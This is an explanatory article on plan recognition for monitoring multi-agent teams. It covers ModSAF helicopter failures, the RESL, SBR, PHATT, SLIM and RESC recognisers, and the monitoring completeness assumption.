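# Plan recognition for monitoring agents: sets of matching hypotheses, the completeness assumption, and use in multi-agent teams

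## What plan recognition is and why a monitor uses it

Plan recognition is the task of inferring which plan an agent is following from the actions an observer can see. The agent and the observer can each be a person, a robot or a computer program. Early work, in the 1970s and 1980s, dealt with programs that tried to follow stories or hold conversations. In monitoring, a later use, an observer follows a group of agents at work and tries to notice when something has gone wrong. The observer usually has no access to the agents' internal states, so it infers their plans from their behaviour. Different plans can produce the same behaviour, so the observer often has to consider several possible plans at once.

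Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, describe a failure in ModSAF, a detailed battlefield simulator for which they were developing software helicopter pilots. Three pilots, a scout and two attackers, were to fly to an agreed way-point, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout flew on towards the enemy. One attacker missed the way-point because its sensor failed, and it followed the scout while the other attacker landed as planned. None of the three pilots detected a problem. People watching such runs typically saw quickly that something was wrong. One attacker had landed and its partner had not, so the two could not be following the same plan, whatever the partner's plan was.

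In another run, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it. One attacker never received the message and stayed on the ground indefinitely while the other two continued the mission. Each pilot assumed the others were acting in coordination with it because it had received no message to the contrary. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from ModSAF and from simulated robot soccer, and the agents did not detect their own error in any of the reported cases. By a preliminary count, more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown in the relations between teammates, such as two of them following different plans.

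### Being told and working it out

An observer can find out what another agent is doing from that agent's reports or by inference. Reports are accurate, but it is hard to get enough of them. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (first published in 2002), Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) estimated how many messages such reports would require for a team of 11 agents that simulated the evacuation of civilians by helicopter. Regular state reports at the required time resolution would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, or roughly five per second from each agent. Announcing only the start and end of each plan would have reduced this to about 2,000. The agents normally exchanged about 100 messages while carrying out the task.

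The agents came from four research groups and already ran at several laboratories and universities. A reporting scheme would have required changing the code at each site, which would have upset timing the developers had carefully set. The code would have had to be changed again whenever the monitoring requirements changed. In some trial runs, the human operators were in different states and had to telephone one another to find out whether the system was working at all.

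The ModSAF pilots also operated in hostile territory, and in some of the failures the radio had broken. Kaminka (2009), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, writes that agents must monitor one another because sensing, actuation and communication fail intermittently. Huber, Durfee and Wellman (2013), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, first presented in 1994, observed that a competing agent may lose an advantage by revealing its goals, and that even cooperating agents may find explicit dialogue too risky or too resource-intensive.

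An agent can report only what it has noticed, so better radios would not fix every weakness of reporting. The attacker that missed the way-point had no change of plan to announce, and its teammates took its silence as agreement. A constant broadcast of every pilot's current plan would have exposed the mismatch, but that kind of reporting requires the most communication.

Some teamwork theorists distinguish passive monitoring, in which an agent waits to be notified of a change, from active monitoring, in which it looks for changes itself. According to Kaminka and Tambe, researchers generally think passive monitoring uses fewer resources but is less reliable. Judging by the evacuation figures, its resource use seems to stay low only while there are few reports.

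Inferring agents' plans from their behaviour adds no traffic and requires no change to the agents. But the observer must know a lot about the plans the agents might follow, and it often ends up with several possible answers. Kaminka and Tambe wanted methods that would still work when communication failed, though they did not propose to abolish it.

### Plans, libraries and hypotheses

A plan, in this literature, is a set of steps for reaching a goal. The steps are often ordered, and a step may itself be a smaller plan. The *plan library* is the observer's stored description of the plans an agent may follow. In ModSAF the library was a tree. The root was the plan to execute the mission, the plans below it were for flying the route or waiting at the way-point, and the leaves were particular ways of flying. Each plan had conditions for starting and stopping, and at any moment a pilot was executing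 a single path from the root to a leaf.

Before the way-point, all three pilots were on the path from "execute mission" through "fly flight plan", "fly route" and "travelling" to "low level". Detecting the way-point was supposed to stop the flight plan and start the waiting plan. The attacker with the faulty sensor didn't detect it, so its program stayed on the old path, as designed.

An *observation* is whatever the observer can detect of an agent's behaviour, such as a movement, a change of altitude or a message. A *matching hypothesis* is a plan in the library that is consistent with what the observer has seen of the agent so far. Four plans from the ModSAF library are enough to show how many hypotheses can match:

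| Plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly the route | fly | flies |
| W: wait at the point | land | flies |
| H: ordered halt | land | lands |
| J: join the scout | fly | lands |

Under H, headquarters has ordered the helicopters to stop at once. Under J, the scout has found the enemy and stays put while the attackers come up to it. "Land" is a slight simplification, since Kaminka and Tambe elsewhere have the scout hovering at low altitude during J. The observer can tell a helicopter that travels forward from one that does not. *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2002) reuses the example for work on larger teams, with the same division of roles for J.

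Observing a single agent always leaves two possible plans. A flying attacker fits F and J, and a landed one fits W and H. A flying scout fits F and W, and a landed one fits H and J. If the observer could assume that the whole team was following one plan, seeing one attacker and the scout would be enough to identify it, because each row of the table shows a different pair of behaviours. A monitor cannot assume that the team shares a plan when its job is to check whether it does.

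The way-point failure is visible in the table because the landed attacker must be in W or H, the flying attacker must be in F or J, and the two lists have no plan in common. The people at the display had made the same inference without needing to know which plan either helicopter was following. The inference depends on each attacker's true plan being on its list, a condition called monitoring completeness.

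### Activities, plans and goals

Activity recognition is a neighbouring task that uses similar methods. It labels raw and possibly noisy sensor data, for example by marking one helicopter as flying and another as landed. According to *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), activity recognition identifies a single activity, while plan recognition identifies how a set of activities fits together into a plan or goal. Work on plans often takes the activity labels as given. For example, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how one agent can build predictive models of another, leaves out activity recognition and assumes that the observer can identify actions.

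Goal recognition is the task of inferring only the goal an agent is pursuing. In the definition used in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), the recogniser receives a description of the environment and its possible actions, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations, and exactly one candidate is assumed to be correct. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by requiring the candidates to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. The output is typically a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each, as in the definition used in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026).

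Some authors use "plan recognition" to mean inferring goals, but the difference between plans and goals matters a good deal for monitoring. All four helicopter plans are part of the same top-level plan, to execute the mission. A recogniser that output "carrying out the mission" for each of the three pilots would be right every time but would miss the failure. A longer list of candidate goals would help only if the goals were about as specific as the plans.

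The candidate plans can come from a library or from a planner. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes both approaches as prevalent. With a library, the observer matches behaviour against stored hierarchies of actions. With a planner, a standard planning algorithm generates plans that the agent might be following, and the observer weighs them against what it sees. A library suits monitoring a designed team because somebody has already written down the team's plans. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe could take the plans from the program that coordinated the evacuation agents, and they argued that the usual complaint against plan recognition, that it presupposes a correct library, did not apply to their case.

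### Agents that ignore, help or mislead the observer

How much a monitor can learn from an observation depends on the agent's attitude to being observed. In *keyhole recognition*, the agent acts without regard to the observer. In *intended recognition*, as Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991) explains it, the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately structuring its activities to make its intentions clear. A speaker who wants to be understood is a typical example. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) instead counts recognition as intended when the agent knows of it. Kautz's definition is more useful for a monitor, because an agent that knows it is being observed may try to deceive the observer rather than make its intentions clear.

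In *adversarial recognition*, the agent tries to hide its goal from the observer. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial agents by the set of possible goals the observer is left with at the end. A cooperative agent acts so that this set conveys what it wants the observer to know, while an adversarial agent acts so that the set reveals nothing about its true goal. The paper studies an agent that must do both at once, before two audiences.

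Deception also undermines the assumption, made by many recognisers, that an agent takes a nearly optimal route to its goal. Under that assumption, each step is evidence against the goals that lie in other directions. A deceptive agent takes a longer route to make this evidence unreliable. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) adds that the classical methods treat each encounter in isolation, and trains a neural network as an observer that can adapt over repeated encounters.

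The team monitors discussed so far all do keyhole recognition. The helicopter pilots fly neither to show one another their plans nor to mislead. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe explicitly assume that their agents send truthful messages and do not try to evade the monitor. This is reasonable when the same people run the team and the monitor. Without the assumption, a landed attacker would no longer be good evidence for W or H.

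### From explaining actions to following agents

The terms "keyhole" and "intended" go back to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who studied conversation and whose work later authors usually date to 1981. In *Beyond question answering* (1982), they argued that people expect a question-answering system to respond to goals they have not stated, so the system should recognise the user's plan and then plan a helpful reply.

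In 1986 Henry Kautz and Allen defined the problem generally as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that explains everything observed. Kautz's 1991 chapter illustrates this with a library of four plans. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, cashing a cheque involves going to the bank, and hiking involves going to the woods. If the observer sees someone get a gun, nothing follows yet, because the library lists the steps in each plan but doesn't rule out other reasons for getting a gun. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every instance of getting a gun belongs to one of the plans that contain it. It then follows that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. If the person next goes to the bank, two unrelated plans, hunting and cashing a cheque, could still explain both actions. Kautz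 therefore also assumes that all the observations belong to a single plan unless there is reason to think otherwise, which leaves only the robbery.

Kautz acknowledged that the method recognises only plans in its library, which suits stereotyped behaviour, and cannot account for some plans being more common than others. Goldman, Geib and Miller objected in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013, first presented in 1999) that it also ignores time. In their example, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator, which are the first steps of both a plan to produce more power and a plan to produce more oxygen. If time passes and the operator does other things while the oxygen generator stays off, the power plan becomes steadily more likely. A theory based only on which plans cover the observed actions cannot use the absence of an action as evidence. Goldman and colleagues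 therefore started from a model of how an agent executes its plans, choosing at each moment among the actions available to it.

Kaminka and Tambe studied agents that change plans in response to events. For example, a pilot stops flying the route when it detects the way-point, sees the enemy or receives an order to halt, and no one can predict which will happen first. The observer has to work out which plan the pilot is following now, and the set of matching plans may change with the next observation. Kaminka and Tambe's method for recognising these plans is close to earlier work by Rao (1994) on reactive plans and by Tambe (1996) on tracking teams.

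## How an observer builds and updates the set of matching plans

Kaminka and Tambe called their recognition method RESL, short for "REal-time Situated Least-commitments". An observer that uses RESL keeps every plan that fits an agent's behaviour and drops a plan only when the behaviour no longer fits it. The observer needs the plan library and, for every plan with visible effects, a description of how those effects look from outside.

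### Tagging the plan tree

RESL works in five steps:

1. Set up the whole library tree separately for each agent under observation, and tag every plan in it as not matching.
2. Attach to each plan the behaviour an observer should expect from it. "Low level", for instance, comes with a speed and an altitude.
3. When an observation of the agent arrives, compare it with these expectations, and tag each plan that has expectations as matching or failing.
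4. Pass the tags through the tree. A plan matches if one of its children matches, and it fails if all of its children fail.
5. Read off the complete paths from root to leaf that still match. Each path is one hypothesis about what the agent is doing.

The observer repeats the last three steps with every new observation. Step 4 matters because many plans have no visible effects of their own. For example, the observer cannot directly see a helicopter "executing the mission", so that plan gets its tag from the plans below it.

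In a run where all three pilots detect the way-point, an outside observer sees the scout flying ahead and both attackers on the ground. The scout's speed and altitude fit "low level", a leaf that occurs under both F (fly the route) and W (wait at the point). The attackers fit "just wait", which occurs under both W and H (ordered halt). The observer therefore holds {F, W} for the scout and {W, H} for each attacker. All three pilots are following W, which appears in all three sets.

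The observer has stored six plans for three agents, and each further agent adds only its own short list. RESL avoids storing a much larger number by not listing the combinations of plans across the team.

RESL also infers some of what an agent believes. If a pilot is still following a plan, it presumably does not believe that any of the conditions for stopping that plan hold. If it has just started a plan, it presumably believes that the starting condition holds. If hypothesis W is correct, a landed attacker has detected the way-point and has not yet heard from the scout. Kaminka and Tambe used such inferences to explain failures they had detected. They warned that the inference about starting conditions works only if the observer recognises a plan as soon as it begins.

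RESL is slow when the plan library is large, because it compares each observation with the expectations of every plan. It also uses only the latest observation, so a flying attacker matches both F and J (join the scout) even in the first minute of the mission, although J normally comes only after the wait.

### Using the order of the steps

*Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2005) addressed both weaknesses with a method that later work calls the Symbolic Behavior Recognizer (SBR). "Symbolic" means that the method outputs every plan consistent with the observations, without ranking them.

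In SBR, each observation is a list of features. For a player in simulated robot soccer, these might include the player's uniform number, position and speed, and whether it has the ball. Each plan sets conditions on some of these features. For example, a plan to kick the ball at the goal requires the ball to be visible and close enough, and the goal to be within shooting distance. To avoid checking every plan, SBR sorts the plans into a decision tree before monitoring starts. Each node tests one feature, and each branch stands for a value of that feature. The observer follows one path down the tree to a leaf, which points to the plans that fit all the values along that path.

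Suppose there are *f* features and *n* plans, and at most *m* plans fit any one observation. In the worst case, the number of steps is proportional to *f* × *n* for RESL's matching and to *f* + *m* for the decision tree. With 10 features, 12,000 plans and at most 20 fitting plans, that is roughly 120,000 steps for RESL and 30 for the tree.

But the tree can become very large, because it has to list a plan under every value of any feature the plan ignores. Avrahami-Zilberbrand (2009) showed in *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* that three plans, each testing a different yes-or-no feature, produce eight leaves. By the same doubling, 20 such plans would produce over a million. Avrahami-Zilberbrand therefore added a branch at each node for plans that ignore the feature tested there. Storage then grows only in proportion to the number of plans, except where plans accept overlapping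 sets of values. However, the search has to follow two branches at each node and may visit the whole tree.

SBR handles the order of steps with time stamps. The library records which plans must follow which, and the observer tags each matching plan with the number of the current observation. It accepts a tag only under one of these conditions:

- the plan already had a tag from the previous observation, so the agent may simply be continuing it;
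- the plan follows another plan that had a tag from the previous observation;
- the plan has no predecessor, so an agent can start it at any time.

The observer then applies the same test to the plan's parent, and so on up to the root. If the test fails at any level, the observer deletes all the tags it added on the way up.

Suppose the helicopter library recorded that W follows F and J follows W, and that an order to halt can come at any time. An attacker flies, lands and flies again:

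| Observation | Plans that fit it alone | Plans that also fit the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flies | F, J | F |
| 2. Lands | W, H | W, H |
| 3. Flies | F, J | F, J |

J drops out of the first row because no wait came before it. It returns in the third row because the attacker may have been waiting. F is also possible there, since it has no predecessor and the pilot could have started the route again.

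Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka compared SBR with RESL on simulated libraries of up to about 12,100 plans. Matching was much faster with the decision tree, even when each plan depended on a single feature. Checking the order ruled out more than half of RESL's hypotheses on average. The reduction was largest when the library put all the steps under each plan in a fixed order, and there was none when the library recorded no order. The order check made SBR slightly slower than RESL at passing tags through the tree, but both methods needed only a few thousandths of a second.

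The simulated agents in these tests always followed the recorded order, because the experimenters generated their behaviour from the same libraries. The results therefore show how much information about order helps when it is correct. The method also requires the observer to have watched from the beginning. An observer that started watching late and saw the attackers already flying to join the scout would reject J because it had never seen them wait, whereas RESL would keep J because it ignores the past.

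### What the agent is doing now and what it has done so far

Working out which plan an agent is following now takes a different computation from working out which plans it has followed so far, because a later observation can change what the observer should think about earlier ones. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka illustrate this with a soccer player whose top-level plans are to defend, attack and score, where scoring can only follow attacking. The player first takes up a position, which fits defending and attacking. It then turns, which fits all three plans. Finally it kicks, which fits only scoring.

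After the kick, the observer concludes that the player's current plan is "scoring". Because scoring never follows defence, the observer can now also rule out that the player was defending earlier. The observer could not rule this out when the player took up its position.

SBR keeps a graph with one level for each observation so that it can answer questions about the past. Each level contains the hypotheses that were possible at that moment, and links connect each hypothesis to the earlier ones it could have followed. The observer finds the possible histories by tracing the links backwards from the latest level. In the helicopter example, two plans match each observation, which would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories if any plan could follow any other, but only three histories follow the links: F-W-J, F-W-F and F-H-F.

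Maintaining the graph takes little computation. If at most *m* plans fit an observation, each new level needs at most *m*² comparisons with the level before it. Writing out the histories can take a lot of computation because there may be so many. With two possible plans at each observation and no information about order, ten observations allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories, although the set of plans for the present still has two members. In the simulations, the number of histories grew exponentially for unordered libraries and stayed very small for fully ordered ones.

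Without the histories, a monitor can still check whether teammates are following the same plan now, but it can't work out when an agent went wrong or what that agent was doing before.

### Missed observations and interrupted plans

If the observer checks order strictly but misses a step, the next step appears to have no predecessor, and the observer discards the correct hypothesis. Avrahami-Zilberbrand therefore let the library's designer label certain steps as ones the observer may fail to see. When SBR looks for a predecessor, it can skip back over these steps to the last one that has a suitable tag. The first and last steps of a sequence cannot be labelled this way. Each label makes more histories possible and lengthens the search, so labelling every eligible step would undo much of the benefit of checking order.

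Interrupted plans cause similar trouble. The basic method lets an agent drop a plan and start another at any moment, but not return to the point where it left off, as people often do. Avrahami-Zilberbrand's example is a web user who breaks off a task to read a news site and then goes back to the task. The extended method records how far each sequence had got and accepts a step that continues from there, even after a gap. Designers can limit this to plans that people are likely to resume, and can cap the length of the interruption.

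Avrahami-Zilberbrand also added minimum and maximum durations. A passenger may stand in an airport's check-in area for a few minutes and a security guard for several hours, so the length of the stay helps distinguish them. If a plan has not yet lasted its minimum duration, the observer tags it as provisional and keeps it under consideration, but does not yet let a later step follow from it.

According to Avrahami-Zilberbrand's analysis, the work per observation stays proportional to the size of the plan library with each of these extensions. The number of hypotheses is harder to control. Allowing for missed steps or resumed plans makes the observer less likely to discard the true plan, but it also keeps more false plans in the set.

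### Listing whole explanations

A helicopter pilot follows one path through its library at a time, so there can never be more current hypotheses than paths. The space-station operator described by Goldman and colleagues may be working towards several goals at once, so a recogniser for such an agent keeps *explanations*, each of which is a set of plans, some perhaps unfinished, that together account for every observed action.

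In Goldman and colleagues' model, the agent first chooses one or more goals and ways of reaching them. This determines its *pending set*, the actions it could take next. The agent performs one of these actions, removes it from the set and adds any actions that can now follow. The recogniser works backwards from each observed action to the goals that would have put it in the pending set.

Suppose the operator opens the panel that the power and oxygen plans share, then checks the temperature, a step in a plan for raising it. If operators never check the temperature idly, three combinations of goals fit these actions: temperature and power, temperature and oxygen, or all three goals.

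The last combination is possible partly because a single action can serve two plans. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017) uses a narrower definition, in which each plan in a hypothesis explains a separate part of the observations, so no action counts twice. This shortens the list of hypotheses but excludes cases where an operator opens one panel for two purposes.

Geib and Goldman developed this approach into a program called PHATT. According to *SLIM* (Mirsky and Gal, 2017), PHATT starts from the first action and builds a tree that connects it to each goal it could serve, leaving the later steps open. For every further action, PHATT goes through all the explanations it has so far. It tries attaching the action wherever it could come next in an existing plan, and also treating it as the start of a new plan. Each attempt that works produces another explanation.

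A kitchen example shows how quickly the number of possible explanations can grow. Suppose a cook knows ten cakes, all of which need flour, sugar, eggs and butter, added in any order. If the cook makes one cake at a time, the observer has ten explanations after each of the four ingredients. If the cook may have several cakes under way, there are 110 explanations after two ingredients, 10 with both ingredients for the same cake and 100 (10 × 10) with each for a different cake. After three ingredients, there are 10 explanations with one cake, 300 with two (three ways to divide the ingredients, with 100 pairs of recipes for each) and 1,000 with three.

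| Ingredients seen | One cake at a time | Several cakes at once | Ways to divide the ingredients | Marks on one shared tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,310 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 16,710 | 15 | 40 |

The explanations multiply because the recipes share their early steps, so no observation excludes any of them. If the first ingredient had been unique to one cake, the observer would have had one recipe to consider for it instead of ten.

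### Putting off the work

The last column of the table corresponds to SBR, which keeps one tree and marks the matching step in each of the ten recipes, so each observation adds ten marks. The marks do not show which ingredients went together. SBR is a *lazy* method, meaning that it builds the full list of explanations only when someone asks for it. The method therefore saves the most work when such requests are rare, or when later observations have already ruled out many possibilities.

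SLIM, Mirsky and Gal's own method, delays building complete plans until somebody needs them. Until then, it connects each new action only to the next level up in the plan and joins these fragments as more actions arrive. If all ten cakes share a sub-plan for making the batter, a single batter fragment can stand for all of them. The observer then has to consider only how to divide the ingredients among batters, which gives the 15 possibilities in the fourth column instead of 16,710 explanations. Mirsky and Gal found SLIM much faster than PHATT, but they acknowledge that the computation it needs still grows exponentially. This is because even the number of ways to divide the ingredients rises faster with every observation, as the table shows.

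Other methods save space by giving up some detail. YAPPR, a successor to PHATT, outputs probabilities for the agent's goals without the complete plans. Geib's *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* borrows a compact form of grammar from linguistics. According to Mirsky and Gal, this approach also assigns probabilities to categories of action instead of producing complete plans. Lesh and Etzioni's *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer* (1995) describes an earlier program that kept a single graph of possible actions and goals and repeatedly removed whatever had become inconsistent. With 249 kinds of goal and 22 kinds of action, it averaged 1.4 seconds of computing time per observed action on a workstation of the period. These savings are less useful to a team monitor, which needs to tell apart plans that serve the same overall goal.

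Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms through Standard Libraries*, ran SBR and PHATT on the same libraries. SBR needed less time and space. The only property of a library that made recognition harder for both programs was its depth, the number of levels between a goal and the actions that carry it out. The space result seems to conflict with Mirsky and Gal's earlier remark that SBR gains its speed by using more space. The comparison measured space by counting the nodes in the plans each program created, and PHATT's many copies brought its count above SBR's.

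The most striking difference in the comparison was on a library for TinkerPlots, a program for teaching statistics to schoolchildren. After four observations, SBR produced 2 explanations and PHATT produced 6,000. Much of the difference came from plans that can contain copies of themselves. PHATT can extend such plans without limit, while SBR can recognise only the plans it laid out at the start. SBR's list was therefore short partly because it left out explanations that the library allowed.

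The version of SBR in the comparison also could not recognise a plan that the agent resumed after working on another. For example, a student might create two samplers (TinkerPlots' devices for drawing random samples) and then go back to add a component to the first. PHATT found this explanation, but SBR did not. Such cases were rare in the artificial libraries that Mirsky and colleagues used for most of their tests, occurring in 2 of 800 runs. Each time, PHATT found one more explanation than SBR. Their frequency in practice depends on how the observed agents work. A student exploring a program may switch between tasks far more than a helicopter pilot does.

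### Committing to one interpretation

An observer can also avoid the growth in hypotheses by keeping only one. *RESC* ("REal-time Situated Commitments"; Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1995) used this approach for simulated fighter pilots in ModSAF. Each pilot had to keep up with an opponent that was manoeuvring to shoot it down, so it could not spend long comparing interpretations.

A RESC pilot models its opponent with the same kind of plan tree that it uses to choose its own actions. It picks one path through the tree, predicts what the opponent will do next and compares the prediction with what it sees. If the opponent begins to turn towards the pilot's aircraft, it may be lining up to fire a missile or starting a half-turn to run away. When RESC has to decide quickly and has no better evidence, it assumes the more dangerous possibility, which here is an attack.

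If the opponent keeps turning after its nose has passed the target, the prediction fails. RESC then abandons the chosen plans one at a time, starting with the most specific, and tries alternatives until one fits. Here it rejects the attack plan and concludes that the opponent is running away. Tambe and Rosenbloom call this *single-state backtracking*, because the pilot looks for a plan that fits the present situation without reconstructing the moment its interpretation went wrong. This keeps the repair fast, and the pilot can continue to fly and fight during it.

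In Tambe and Rosenbloom's tests, at most 17% of tracking steps involved a failed prediction, and the pilot generally recovered in time to respond. But even with a single hypothesis for each opponent, the pilot did not have enough computing time to keep up with four opponents at once, and it was shot down.

Repairing an interpretation does not always remove the conclusions the pilot drew from it. If the pilot has inferred that the opponent fired a missile, it keeps that belief even after deciding that the opponent is doing something else, because the opponent may have fired before changing its plan. This did no harm in the case Tambe and Rosenbloom describe. The opponent's new manoeuvre prevented it from guiding a missile, so the pilot concluded that any missile already in the air was harmless.

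RESC can also detect a wrong choice only when a prediction fails, and some wrong choices never lead to a failed prediction. For example, an attack helicopter stays on the ground whether it is waiting at the way-point or has been ordered to halt. If RESC chose the waiting plan but the pilot had been ordered to halt, RESC's predictions would keep matching for as long as the helicopter stayed there. RESL would have kept both plans as hypotheses.

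## Monitoring completeness: the assumption that the true plan is in the set

Monitoring completeness is the condition that the true plan is always in the observer's set of hypotheses. RESL meets this condition in the example of the ordered halt, but RESC may not.

### The definition

M(A, B/P) stands for the set of plans that observer A considers possible for agent B while B is in fact following plan P. The P after the slash is a fact about B, which A usually does not know. Kaminka and Tambe define A's monitoring of B as *complete* if, for every plan P that B may execute,

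P ∈ M(A, B/P).

A's monitoring of a team is complete if its monitoring of every member is complete. Kaminka builds the set of hypotheses for the whole team by taking every combination that has one plan from each member's set:

M(A, T) = M(A, B₁) × M(A, B₂) × … × M(A, Bₙ).

If each agent's true plan is in that agent's set, the true combination is in this product. If even one agent's true plan is missing from its set, every combination is wrong. An observer that belongs to the team knows its own plan, so M(A, A/P) = {P}.

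For the helicopters, the sets follow from who flies and who lands under each plan:

| True plan P | M(A, attacker/P) | M(A, scout/P) |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly the route | {F, J} | {F, W} |
| W: wait at the point | {W, H} | {F, W} |
| H: ordered halt | {W, H} | {H, J} |
| J: join the scout | {F, J} | {H, J} |

Each of the eight sets contains the plan at the start of its row, so the monitoring is complete.

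The words "may execute" matter because an observer can safely leave out a plan that an agent cannot yet start. In a partial list of hypotheses for the way-point failure, Kaminka and Tambe give a flying attacker only the plan F. Leaving out J does no harm at that stage, because the attackers cannot start J until the scout has found the enemy. But an observer that left J out for the whole mission would lose completeness as soon as the attackers set off to join the scout.

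Whenever two plans in the table can look alike, both also appear in both sets. Completeness does not require this. Kaminka gives a counterexample in which M(A, B/P) = {P, R} and M(A, B/Q) = {Q, R}. Each set contains the true plan and both contain R, but Q is missing from the first and P from the second. Kaminka excludes such cases with a separate symmetry assumption, which some of the proofs about disagreement need.

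### How common the assumption is

Kaminka and Tambe stated the condition because their guarantees about failure detection depend on it. They reported that it generally held when they used RESL in ModSAF and in simulated soccer. Kaminka and Bowling added that plan-recognition work commonly assumes it for individual agents, and that it generally held in their own applications. In 2009 Kaminka repeated both points but extended the second from their own applications to "many applications". These are judgements from experience with particular systems, without a count of how often the true plan was in the set.

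Kaminka cites three works as examples of the common assumption, and each of them assumes something different.

Tambe's 1996 work on tracking teams extended RESC into a program called RESCteam. Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper (1998), in *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness*, explain that RESCteam keeps only one interpretation active at a time. They wanted to identify groups of vehicles from the way they moved. If a formation fitted both enemy tanks and friendly anti-aircraft vehicles, RESCteam would report only one, which they considered hazardous, while RESL would report both. In a preliminary trial with speed as the only evidence, RESL kept both an attack plan and a defence plan as hypotheses for a vehicle until a change of speed ruled one out.

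A tracker with a single hypothesis cannot satisfy the definition when two plans look the same. A grounded attacker behaves identically under W and H, so a tracker with no other evidence gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one of them. Tambe's work makes the weaker assumption that the true plan is in the library, where RESCteam can find it if a prediction fails, rather than in the current set.

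Kaminka also cites Intille and Bobick (1999), who recognised American football plays by matching the players' movements against a library of team plays. This assumes that the play is in the library and that all the players are executing it. If one player runs a different play, the true combination of plays is not among the hypotheses. RESCteam has a similar limit, since Kaminka describes its one hypothesis as always coherent, with the team in agreement. Both systems therefore leave out the combinations that matter most to a monitor looking for disagreement.

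The third example fits the remark least well. Devaney and Ram (1998) write in *Needles in a Haystack* that their assumptions differ radically from the traditional ones in plan recognition. Their approach recognises patterns in individual movements and generalises from them to large-scale behaviour. The data, as Devaney (1998) describes them in *Plan Recognition in Complex Spatial Domains*, came from training battles at the US Army's National Training Center, with hundreds of participants over several days. The task was to find repeated patterns of movement that corresponded to planned manoeuvres. For such a system, completeness can only mean that every manoeuvre of interest leaves a pattern it can detect, and a manoeuvre that the troops carried out only once might not.

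Older work better supports the claim that the assumption is common, at least for the plan library. According to *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), most research on plan recognition relied on a complete set of stored plans, and the resulting systems failed when they encountered a new plan. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) explains that assuming every agent's knowledge of planning is valid and complete allows one library to serve for all of them.

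### What has to hold for the true plan to be in the set

Even if the plan library is complete, the true plan can be missing from the set of hypotheses because the observer expects the wrong behaviour from it, discards it too early or is slow to notice that the agent has switched to it.

If the true plan is not in the library, the set may be wrong without showing any sign of error. Suppose a pilot leaves the route to search for a missing teammate, under a plan that nobody has entered. The helicopter is flying, so the observer holds {F, J}, but both hypotheses are wrong.

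The observer's model of behaviour must also allow what the agent actually does under each plan. Even a small mistake can violate this requirement. In one passage, Kaminka and Bowling write that a scout seen flying could be following W or J, although in their own example the scout lands under J. An observer whose library contained this mistake would expect the scout to fly under J, so when the scout landed to wait for the attackers, the observer would hold only {H}.

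Faulty equipment can have the same effect, which is awkward for a monitor meant to catch failures. The attacker whose sensor missed the way-point kept flying the route normally, so F stayed in its set. But if a helicopter came down with engine trouble while its pilot was still following F, the set would be {W, H}, which omits F. Completeness therefore holds when a fault leaves an agent following the wrong plan, but may fail when a fault changes how the plan looks from outside.

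Discarding hypotheses can also remove the true plan from the set. Kaminka and Tambe allow an observer to use heuristics and outside knowledge to remove from RESL's set plans that seem wrong or useless for monitoring. Each such rule must keep the true plan in every situation the agent may meet. SBR's check on the order of steps fails to do this when the observer starts watching late, and RESC fails whenever it commits to the wrong one of two similar plans.

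Finally, the definition does not mention time, but a real observer takes time to notice that an agent has changed plans. Suppose the observer looks at the helicopters in turn, and both attackers land at the way-point after it last looked at either of them. When it next looks at one attacker, it updates that pilot's set to {W, H} but still holds the outdated {F, J} for the other. These are the same two sets as in the real way-point failure, so the observer would report a disagreement between two pilots who are both following W. The scout's set stays correct through the switch even if the observer doesn't look, because the scout flies under both F and W.

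### What completeness does not guarantee

"Complete" also describes failure detection that misses no failures. A monitor can have complete sets and still miss failures. Kaminka and Tambe tested a case in which both attackers missed the way-point and the scout did not, with one of the attackers as the monitor. The monitor knew that its own plan was F, and it held {F, J} for the other attacker and {F, W} for the scout. Of the four possible combinations, the true one has both attackers following F and the scout following W. Another has all three pilots following F, with nothing wrong. The monitor preferred combinations with more agreement, so it chose the one with all three following F and missed the failure. Conversely, a monitor that raised an alarm at every moment would never miss a failure, even if the true plan were absent from all its sets.

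Completeness can also be a property of an algorithm, as in the title *Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition*. SBR is complete in that it returns every plan in the library that fits the observations, but it cannot return a plan that is missing from the library or has the wrong expectations attached. Monitoring completeness does not require the set to include every plan that fits an observation, since an observer may safely drop J while no attacker can yet be following it.

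Monitoring can be complete without full observability, as in the helicopter table, where the observer sees only whether each machine is flying or has landed. Kautz, whose examples include an observer working out what a cook is making, also allows for actions that nobody reports. But even a perfect view of the kitchen would not put the right dish in the set if the cook were following a recipe missing from the observer's cookbook.

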